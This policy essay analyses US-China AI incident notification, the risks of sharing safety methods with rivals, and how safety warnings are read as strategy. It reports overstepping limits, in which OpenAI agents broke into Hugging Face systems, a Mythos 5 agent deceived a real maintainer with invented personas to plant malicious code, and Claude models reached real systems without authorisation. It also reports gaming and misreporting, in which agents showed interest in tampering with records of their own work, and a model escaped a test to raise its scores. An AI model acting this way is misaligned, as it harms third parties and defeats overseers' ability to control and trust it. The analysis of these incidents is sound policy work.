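For five weeks, foreign readers knew more about what the models could do than about how poorly OpenAI had monitored them. Hugging Face widened this gap in late July with a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own notice (Fortune, 2026). *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already asked for "far more details" so that others could learn from the case.

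OpenAI also brought in two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour. The groups found that no agent had alerted a human and that at least a fifth had shown interest in tampering with the records of their own work, ChinaTalk reports. Both OpenAI and the outside reviewers published Chinese translations of their reports, so they evidently wanted Chinese readers to see the admissions.

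### Chinese and Western readings

Much of the Chinese coverage treated the incident as an American failure and a Chinese success. On the social network Weibo, state-led channels promoted hashtags saying that OpenAI had lost control of its model and that Hugging Face had sought help from a Chinese one. The Chinese model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face had turned to it because the American models it tried first refused to process data about the attack. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that GLM-5.2 had "saved the day".

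That probably overstates GLM-5.2's role. A Hugging Face manager said the model had helped contain the attack quickly, but the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read both August reports and found no evidence that open models had helped much while it was under way. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face mostly used GLM-5.2 to investigate afterwards.

Other Chinese readers were more interested in the danger. *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, asked how developers could detect such behaviour in time and stop agents from making it worse by working together. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, thought the agents' persistence mattered most. A human hacker gives up after several hundred failures, he wrote, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and still succeed, which makes attacks much cheaper. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute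 under the industry ministry, concluded that defenders must use AI against AI. Zhou and Huang both drew lessons for Chinese companies and said little about American intentions.

On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel under the state broadcaster, accused Anthropic of presenting commercial competition as a safety issue. It also called for a definition of safety that both countries could accept.

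The incident seems to have increased Chinese concern about control more than fear of dominance. The Chinese standards committee's September framework includes a closely matching case, in which models broke out of a test environment to raise their scores. The state security minister named two models as threats that month, but neither had taken part in the break-in. This fits the first stage of the worked example, when a visible loss of control makes a system look less useful as a weapon. But the evidence is thin, and officials may say less in public about the abilities that worry them most. ChinaTalk judges that Beijing does not yet see AI's cyber threats as urgent.

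American reporters focused more on what the models had achieved. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) described the incident as a sign that models are getting better at complex attacks, particularly without safeguards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

The analyst Justin Sherman rejected the idea of a simple contest between the United States and China. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026), he argued that an American ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. The August reports, which came out after he wrote, weaken his claim that GLM-5.2 provided a defence. But the American models did refuse, so his warning about a ban still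 has force.

### The British test of Mythos 5

A second incident came to light within weeks. The British AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models at simulated hacking tasks. In ten of those attempts, agents also acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

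In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no harm from the attempt. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these did not escape, because AISI had given them internet access on purpose. Mistakes in the setup led some to believe they could not solve the task within its limits. AISI also published parts of the model's reasoning. In one passage, quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, though it seems to have decided the developers were part of the test.

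The August report attributes the behaviour to several factors, including that the agent kept looking for ways to finish a hard task and that nobody had told it to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people. In some runs it acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI cautions that it saw only a few such events, under very specific conditions, and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack. Anthropic first responded in August that the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to test increasingly capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

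Anthropic had also found problems in its own tests. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January, that the search had missed, as it explained in a September assessment of all four.

The Hugging Face disclosures gave away much more capability than AISI's report:

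| | Hugging Face break-in | AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The agents broke into a company's live systems | The most serious attempts failed |
| Main skill shown | Finding unknown flaws and combining them into a complete attack | Persistence and impersonation |
| Models | One released, one secret and more capable | Both already known to the public |
| Failure of control | OpenAI missed warnings for about two months | AISI left internet access open and did not monitor the tests live |

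Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of its hacking skill, so a rival would have learned little new about that skill from AISI's report. The surprise was that the model would deceive real people to finish a task, which is a reason to raise p more than s.

Both OpenAI and AISI stress that they had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions. Like the filters on Mythos Preview, these safeguards reassure people who worry about an accident with a commercial product, but not a government that fears dominance.

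### The US-China incident channel

For four days after announcing the attack, Hugging Face did not know whose AI agent was responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have spent those days suspecting the US government. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in a document that two powers that already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

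Such incidents can cross borders. In June 2026, an OpenAI model that was being trained and tested entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The previous official talks had taken place two years earlier (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). In September, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

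Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are short and nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and the incident channel. The main difference is that the White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government says "AI". If American officials began to apply their term only to the most advanced systems, China might expect notice of incidents that Washington considered outside the agreement.

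*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. When Trump agreed to the channel, according to the same article, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

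EconoTimes notes that the public statements do not say who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what a government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest building on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They infer from its history that such talks can last if officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see a practical benefit. They want the AI dialogue running before a crisis.

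It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. Afterwards he said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which is broader than what Bessent announced. As of early December there was no clear public sign that the incident channel was working.

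The Shenzhen meeting also showed that the talks had done little to ease the fear of dominance. In the same interview, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Days before the meeting, his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

### What a notice could contain

Neither government has published a form for an incident notice. The two July incidents suggest what each piece of information would do for the recipient and what it would reveal:

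| Information | Use to the recipient | Capability exposed |
|---|---|---|
| That an incident occurred, when, and that it was unintended | Helps it tell an accident from an attack | Little |
| Who is affected | Lets it warn and protect the victims | Little, unless the target was known to be hard to break into |
| Whether the incident is contained | Helps it decide whether to disconnect systems | Little |
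| Which software needs fixing | Lets it close the same route | Some, because it shows what kind of flaw the system can find |
| The method of attack | Helps experts study the failure | A great deal, and others could copy it |
| The model involved | Shows which other users may be at risk | A great deal if the model is secret |
| How the developer trained the model | Helps explain why it misbehaved | Most of all, because it could help a rival build one |

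On 20 July, a useful notice about Hugging Face would have needed only a few sentences. It could have said that AI agents being tested at an American company had entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, that nobody had intended this, and that the company had begun to contain the activity. It would not have revealed that OpenAI had a secret model more capable than Sol.

A notice with so little detail may not reassure anyone. The recipient has only the sender's word that the incident was an accident and is over. A government that had ordered an attack could send the same message as cover. OpenAI's first public notice contained far more, yet within three days experts were asking for details. Zhou, the Chinese security executive, wants reports to separate confirmed facts from speculation and to state what still lacks evidence. A few sentences sent through a diplomatic channel would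 leave much of that out.

The severity of the problem depends on where the harm occurred. If a Chinese company is the victim, its engineers can check the dates and affected systems against their own records and see whether the activity has stopped, even if they know nothing about the model. If the incident stayed inside an American laboratory, Chinese officials can't check anything, and a notice with few details gives them little more than a reason to worry.

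Even an unverified notice can stop a government from responding to an accident as if it were an attack. Persuading that government that the other side controls its AI is a more ambitious aim. To do that, the side that sent the notice could send a fuller account once it has fixed the flaws, with findings from outside reviewers as in the OpenAI case. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, suggests cooperation could start with technical information that reveals no sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hold it back.

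The lack of an agreed threshold weakens the channel even when nobody uses it. If Beijing receives no reports for six months, it cannot tell whether American companies had no incidents or Washington decided none was serious enough to report. Washington would face the same uncertainty about Chinese companies.

The channel also depends on how quickly developers notice their own failures. OpenAI took 11 days to detect the July escape, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. A government that honestly reported an incident that late could look as if it had been hiding it.

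## Why sharing safety methods can make a rival stronger

A state that fears an accident in a rival's AI project can teach the rival how to test models, train them to behave and keep them under control. Fewer accidents would protect both countries, but teaching these methods can also make the rival's AI stronger. Some safety methods also improve a model's performance. Others leave its abilities unchanged but make it obey more reliably, so its owner can trust it with more work, including military work.

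RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary for American policymakers, describes both problems. It recommends that American specialists talk to their Chinese counterparts about AI safety, but suggests that avoiding technical subjects may be the "safer bet".

### Safety methods that improve performance

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kind of answers that people prefer. It usually has three steps:

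1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and people choose the best.
2. The developer trains a second model on those choices, so that it can predict how people would rate a new answer.
3. The developer adjusts the original model until its answers earn higher predicted ratings.

Safety researchers helped develop RLHF to make models follow human intentions. It also made the models much more useful, because people give high ratings to clear and helpful answers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites RLHF as an example of a "capability externality", a performance gain that is a by-product of safety work. RAND adds that developers can use RLHF to train a model to support any set of values, whether freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

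Developers around the world already use RLHF, so the United States would give nothing away by explaining it to China today. The concern applies to newer training methods that companies have kept secret.

Evaluations can also serve as training material. A test of hacking skill typically consists of a set of tasks and a way to check whether the model completed each one. A developer can let a model attempt the tasks many times and reinforce whatever led to success. A developer that never trains on the tasks can still use the score as a target.

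People who design evaluations also look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, because a test that misses a dangerous ability makes the model look safer than it is. These elicitation techniques work just as well outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers now include the phrase in their models' standing instructions.

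Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers. Safety researchers hope to use it to show that a system is safe enough for its purpose. But someone who learns which parts do useful work may also find a way to do that work with less computing power. According to RAND, interpretability findings have inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems in a few cases. The new designs were more efficient but no safer. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

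A state can describe how it organises a hacking test without revealing the tasks. An interpretability finding is harder to share safely, because the researchers who made it may not foresee how a designer will use it.

### Why control makes AI more useful to its owner

Better control over an AI system is valuable even if the system becomes no more capable. A general will hesitate to put an AI system in charge of drones if it might ignore an order to stop. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, and says it could also help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously".

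*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the idea that sharing safety methods can make a rival stronger. This research agenda had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of American and Chinese AI companies. It describes doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents, and the contributors want to remove that obstacle so that people can adopt AI with confidence. A government that fears a rival's AI may prefer that these doubts continue to slow the rival's adoption.

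Wider use can also cancel the gain in safety. If a control method halves the number of accidents per task, and the owner then gives AI three times as many tasks, the total number of accidents rises by half. RAND worries that China might put slightly safer but still unreliable systems into military roles, where they could start a crisis, or into important civilian roles, where an accident could spread beyond China's borders.

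Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that although a misaligned AGI might take power for itself, people who want to use an AGI to take power need it to be aligned, at least well enough to carry out their plans. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

They write that some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid this trade-off by not raising the risk of misuse. They also recommend other measures against misuse, including good governance and robustness, which means that a model keeps to its rules when someone tries to trick it. But robustness does little to reassure a rival state, because it does not restrict the model's owner.

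A state that shares a control method may also draw attention to its own power. To recommend the method, the state has to show that the method works, and the best evidence is a capable system that has followed its operators' instructions. If the United States gave China such evidence, Chinese officials would learn that American agencies can probably rely on their own AI too. By the earlier formula, this evidence lowers the officials' total fear only if they expect more harm from an escaped system than from American dominance.

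### The history of nuclear locks

American officials faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code from a higher authority. It protects against thieves and rogue officers but does not make the weapon more or less powerful. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines why the United States shared this technology with one rival and withheld it from other countries.

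In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Ding's study, say it did so because both countries clearly stood to gain from preventing an accidental escalation, and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. They worked much like combination locks, so Soviet engineers could use the idea to design a lock for their own weapons. RAND adds that earlier contact between American and Soviet specialists helped.

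Engineers built later, more sophisticated PALs deep inside the warhead to make them harder to bypass, so a full explanation of the lock would also have described parts of the bomb. Ding argues that experts can explain a simple device in a speech or a short paper, but to pass on a complex one, they have to work closely with their counterparts and answer detailed questions. That requires trust between the two groups and gives each more chances to learn the other's secrets.

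China asked for help with PALs in the 1990s. The Clinton administration refused, partly because it feared the technology would reveal too much about American warheads. American and Chinese weapons scientists also had little experience of working together. An exchange between their laboratories began in 1994 but ended in 1999 amid accusations of Chinese nuclear spying. RAND concludes that the lack of earlier contact hindered cooperation with both China and Pakistan, though other circumstances tended to favour sharing.

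After the attacks of September 2001, the United States feared that militants might obtain a Pakistani nuclear weapon and considered helping Pakistan secure its arsenal. According to RAND, American policymakers worried that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to ready for launch. A country without reliable locks can guard against theft by storing warheads apart from their missiles. If it trusts its locks, it can keep the weapons assembled and ready to fire, which leaves less time to correct a mistake in a crisis. The overall risk of nuclear war could therefore rise even if each weapon became safer.

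Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. They also feared that the Americans would use the cooperation to learn about Pakistan's arsenal. China has reason for a similar suspicion about AI safety talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials were defending such talks on the grounds that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

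The PAL cases are a good test of how control affects use because a lock adds nothing to a bomb's explosive power. They are a weaker guide to methods such as RLHF, which can make a system both more capable and more obedient. A lock is also a separate part, whereas much of a model's obedience comes from training. The nearest equivalents to an early PAL are tools that work outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

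### Which kinds of cooperation carry the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, set out four risks that a state takes when it cooperates with a rival on AI safety:

- **More capable AI everywhere.** The research may improve the most advanced systems or make them more suitable for use.
- **Gains for the rival.** The rival may catch up by using the results, or the knowledge and equipment that the partners share along the way.
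- **Exposure of other secrets.** To estimate what AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know its weak points.
- **Openings for sabotage.** A participant could insert a backdoor, which is a hidden way to get into a jointly built system or interfere with it.

They then rate four areas of work against these risks. Verification here means research on how to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations are methods for testing what a model can do and how safe it is.

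| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Gains for the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

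Bucknall and colleagues judge that states can cooperate more easily on verification research and protocols, but they do not advise states to avoid the other two areas.

Protocols get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what all sides already know and don't require access to anyone else's AI. The main danger is political, because states and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception, but they give the example of Chinese authorities, who have required foreign companies in China to follow telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had largely shaped.

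Verification research scores well because it aims to confirm a claim a developer has already made, which usually reveals less than searching for new abilities. The parties can also agree in advance what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries let others fly over their territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Some secrets could still leak if the work requires detailed knowledge of a country's chips or data centres. A participant might also plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

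Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A partner could use a computing cluster built for safety research to train a harmful system, although the other partners would have a better chance of noticing. If the partners build on existing national systems, they may have to reveal how those systems work. Testing software is less risky. Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing platform, probably exposes no sensitive information about national infrastructure.

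The risk of sharing evaluation methods depends on what they test. To test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, experts need to know a lot about such weapons, and joint work could pass that knowledge to the rival. Elicitation techniques could improve the rival's models, and a joint test might give its experts access to the model being tested. Testing whether models make false or biased statements carries much less risk.

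All these ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much past cooperation had helped a rival, and they set no numerical threshold between "minimal" and "moderate". They also left each area's specific benefits to later research, so the ratings alone are not enough to judge whether a moderate risk is worth taking.

The ratings also give little weight to the problem that worried American officials about Pakistan. Bucknall and colleagues mention that safety advances could make a system more suitable for use, but they rate protocols as minimal because protocols add no new knowledge. A good protocol could still give a government the confidence to use AI more widely. RAND acknowledges that even nontechnical cooperation can have this effect, though such cooperation would generally not leak the most sensitive technical details.

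### Incident standards and test procedures

Incident standards are one of the most promising subjects for a protocol, and the new US-China channel still needs them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident, then specify how serious an incident must be, what information to share and who should receive it. Countries could do all of this without explaining how their models work.

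The United States could learn from China about reporting AI incidents. RAND notes that by January 2025 all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts also saw room for the two countries to agree on communication procedures for a crisis, despite their rivalry and American accusations of AI theft.

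A shared definition would probably also leave the balance of power much as it was. CNA (2023), an American research organisation, studied why great powers succeed or fail at cooperating on nuclear risk. One factor was whether policymakers thought cooperation would leave one side better off relative to the other. It advised American policymakers to look for areas where neither side would gain much more than the other.

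The two governments also plan to discuss harder subjects, including how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Bessent expects them to exchange testing methods as well. That would be cooperation on evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier than cooperation on protocols.

QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, proposes limiting the risk by having the two countries discuss how to look for dangers but not reveal what they find. For example, they could compare ways to organise a red team, a group that tries to break a model's safeguards, without describing the tactics that work. They could also discuss how to run laboratory studies that use harmless substitutes to test whether AI helps people make dangerous substances. They could discuss filters and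 usage restrictions, but not methods that require access to a model's inner workings.

This rule works well for laboratory safety but less well for hacking tests, where the procedure can be the valuable part. For example, a rival could use Anthropic's account of how it tested Mythos Preview to organise its own search for software flaws. Before sharing each procedure, American and Chinese officials would need to review it with advice from people who know how attackers work.

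### When to share and when to withhold

Withholding safety methods may only delay rivals, but RAND argues that even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading companies speeds up. It accepts that China's highly skilled researchers will probably discover most of what American researchers know. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, and many leading Chinese models are open-weight. If a Chinese developer is six months behind, a method that saves it two months removes a third of the American lead.

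The prospect of independent discovery reduces both the benefit and the drawback of sharing. If China would find a method within three months, the United States gives up only three months of exclusive use by sharing it, but Chinese systems are also safer for only those three months. The decision therefore depends on what could happen in that time. If China is already running a system that might escape control, those could be the most dangerous months of all. If its systems are still too weak to cause a catastrophe, the United States can wait.

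The Chinese and Pakistani cases suggest that waiting has a downside if the two sides have no working relationship. RAND therefore recommends that American and Chinese experts get to know each other now, even if they share no technical secrets, so that they can cooperate more closely later.

A rival's weak safeguards can also endanger a state that withholds its safety methods. The *Foreign Affairs* essay cites American government research on R1-0528, a 2025 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard tricks for bypassing safeguards produced harmful answers 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. Because anyone can download R1-0528, a criminal could use it against American targets without China's involvement.

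Sharing filtering methods would do little to make an open-weight model safer, since users can remove the filters. Bengio and colleagues say that the safeguard hardest to remove after release is careful selection of the training data, for example by leaving out material relevant to weapons. This method is attractive to share because it makes the released model less capable of harm without making it more useful as a weapon. China could still train a version on unfiltered data for its own use, but it wouldn't need American help to do so.

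The earlier formula can also show when the danger from an unsafe rival outweighs the risk of strengthening it. With the roles reversed, H is the harm that the United States expects from a Chinese project. The original values (s = 0.4, p = 0.3, L = 100 and D = 60) give an H of 28.8. If a shared method lowers the chance of escape, p, to 0.2 and nothing else changes, H falls to 27.2. But if the method also helps China build more capable AI and raises s to 0.45, H rises to 30.6, and the United States would have done better to keep the method secret.

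The result changes if an escape would be much worse for the United States. With L at 300, the same method and the same rise in s lower H from 52.8 to 48.6. The United States should then share the method even though it makes China's AI stronger. An L this high is most plausible for a system that could spread through the internet or disrupt networks worldwide. If an accident would mostly harm the country where it happened, L would be lower for everyone else and the case for sharing would be weaker.

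A state should usually be willing to share incident definitions and general safety procedures, because they reveal little and both sides need them. It should usually withhold unpublished training methods, elicitation techniques and interpretability findings that could lead to more efficient designs. It should make an exception when the rival is close to running a system that could cause a catastrophe beyond the rival's borders and the method would substantially reduce that risk. Even then, it should share the simplest version that works, as the United States did with early permissive action links (PALs) for nuclear weapons.

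Such an exception also depends on whether the rival would use the system without help. If the rival is holding back because it can't control the system well, a shared method may lead it to deploy AI it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, as American officials feared with Pakistan's weapons. If it would deploy the AI anyway, the method mainly makes that AI safer. An outside government can check whether the rival has already put unreliable AI into military or other critical systems, but military deployments are often secret.

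## How statements about safety are read as statements of strategy

Developers publish plans as well as test results. A company that argues for a safety measure usually explains what it expects AI to be able to do, how soon, and how its government should prepare. If the plan involves staying ahead of other countries, a rival can also learn from it what the company wants to do with its lead.

A rival can sometimes repeat a test but cannot check a plan in the same way, so it has to judge whether the people who wrote the plan are sincere. It will probably start by asking what they gain if others believe them.

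### Why a rival discounts self-serving warnings

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished signals from indices. A signal in his sense, such as a diplomatic note, proves nothing by itself, because a deceitful government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is evidence that observers believe because it seems too closely tied to a state's real abilities or intentions to be faked.

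Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), studied how states that distrust each other can become less afraid. His answer relies on costly signals, which are acts that others believe because they involve a sacrifice that a well-meaning state would risk but an aggressive one would not. Kydd applies the idea to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, where a government planning to invade Western Europe would have kept them.

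A warning about AI is easy to publish, and it may benefit the company that issues it. Suppose Chinese officials see a 40 percent chance that an American company is sincere about safety, and think a sincere company would issue a certain warning 90 percent of the time. If the warning brought no commercial benefit, an insincere company might issue it only 10 percent of the time, and the officials should raise their estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86 percent, after hearing it. But if the warning also helped the company win restrictions on its competitors, an insincere company might issue it 80 percent of the time, and the officials should raise their estimate only to about 43 percent.

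The officials would still have learned nothing about whether the warning was true. A company can profit from a real danger, and a government that dismisses the warning because the company profits may fail to prepare.

### Anthropic's case for an American lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay published five weeks after the company withheld Mythos Preview, describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028 and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting AI to use faster.

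Anthropic gives two safety reasons for preferring a large American lead. The first is that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The second is that a large lead gives the United States more influence over how others handle safety. Anthropic therefore expects talks with Chinese experts, which it supports, to go best when the lead is large. It sees a need for this influence, saying that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of the previous year.

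Anthropic is also open about its political reasons, which include the fear that the Chinese Communist Party would use advanced AI for repression, military advantage and hacking. People who share that fear can consistently want both a lead and cooperation, and governments have pursued both before. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks about limiting them. The Soviet delegation walked out when the missiles arrived in 1983, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban that class of missile.

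A Chinese official who reads the essay as a plan would learn several things:

- Anthropic expects AI that transforms economies and armies by 2028, and expects AI to speed up its own development.
- It wants models released in the United States in 2028 to have no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030.
- It expects democracies to use that time to set the rules for AI.
- It expects the lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and strategic competition as well as AI governance.

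Under the earlier formula, such a plan could increase a rival's fear even if the rival believed all of it. A lead that allows more time for safety work might lower p from 0.3 to 0.2, which alone would reduce the rival's fear slightly. But the plan also describes how the United States would use its advantage, which may raise D above its original 60. If D rises above 65, the rival's fear exceeds its original level of 28.8, and when D is 75, it reaches 32.

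### Why one aim can seem to serve the other

The essay ends with three requests to policymakers: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing it through thousands of fraudulent accounts. All three requests would protect the lead, and none is about talks with Chinese experts. Anthropic also does not commit to using any of the 12 to 24 months to develop AI more slowly. A Chinese reader could conclude that the aim is to keep the lead and that safety is the justification for it.

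Anthropic writes that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access and could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. An official in Beijing can apply the same reasoning to Washington. Anthropic could reply that American companies are free to refuse their government, as it refused in its dispute over military uses, but the June order that made it cut off foreign users weakened that reply.

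Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, responded to the essay with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). The article calls the essay closer to a lobbying document than to independent research and says it has three commercial aims: to make Anthropic's technology look superior, to weaken competitors and to win customers abroad. As evidence, the article cites Anthropic's high prices and its job advertisements for geopolitical analysts, with salaries of up to $295,000.

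Academic readers have made a more careful version of the argument. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui examine a policy essay that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in June. They accept that safety and profit can support each other. They note that compulsory testing would be little burden to Anthropic, which already tests its models extensively, but a greater one to smaller companies and open-source developers. Amodei also proposed a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and Yao and Guo ask why a rule meant to protect humanity would stop at the American border. For a reader in China, that limit probably matters more than the commercial motive, because the ban as worded would not cover weapons used abroad.

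Similar complaints go back further. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translates a Chinese commentary on an earlier Amodei essay. The commentator objected to Amodei's claim that a larger American lead leaves more time to make AI safe, and thought it quietly made China responsible for any danger. When Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr suggested that the company had timed the accusation to help it in its contract dispute with the Pentagon, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*.

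Some Western writers share parts of this criticism. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how limits on computing power began among safety researchers as a way to prevent misuse by anyone and became a way to slow China in particular. It also quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the US and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Chinese readers can take his later support for winning the race as proof that he never meant the warning, but he may have changed his mind once a race seemed unavoidable.

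Jeffrey Ding, who studied the sharing of nuclear locks, writes in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that he is not convinced a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which extra competitors can raise or lower the danger depending on conditions. He welcomes Anthropic's wish to talk to Chinese experts but expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation. The controls could do particular harm if checks built into chips turned out to be a good way to verify an agreement. He adds that the controls might still be worth it, but that Anthropic should admit the drawback.

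### The DeepSeek researcher's post

The reaction reached Chinese engineers in September 2026, when a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, spread widely. Liu writes the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips. Zhang reports that Liu expected AI to match his skill within six months to a year but saw no point in slowing down, because other companies would build the same systems anyway.

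Liu thought society might end up with either shared abundance or a few companies controlling the best AI while everyone else makes do with weaker versions. He trusted neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to prevent the second outcome. He wrote that Anthropic holding the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He gave this as a reason for working at DeepSeek, which releases its models openly. An American argument for a permanent lead may therefore give Chinese engineers a reason to work faster.

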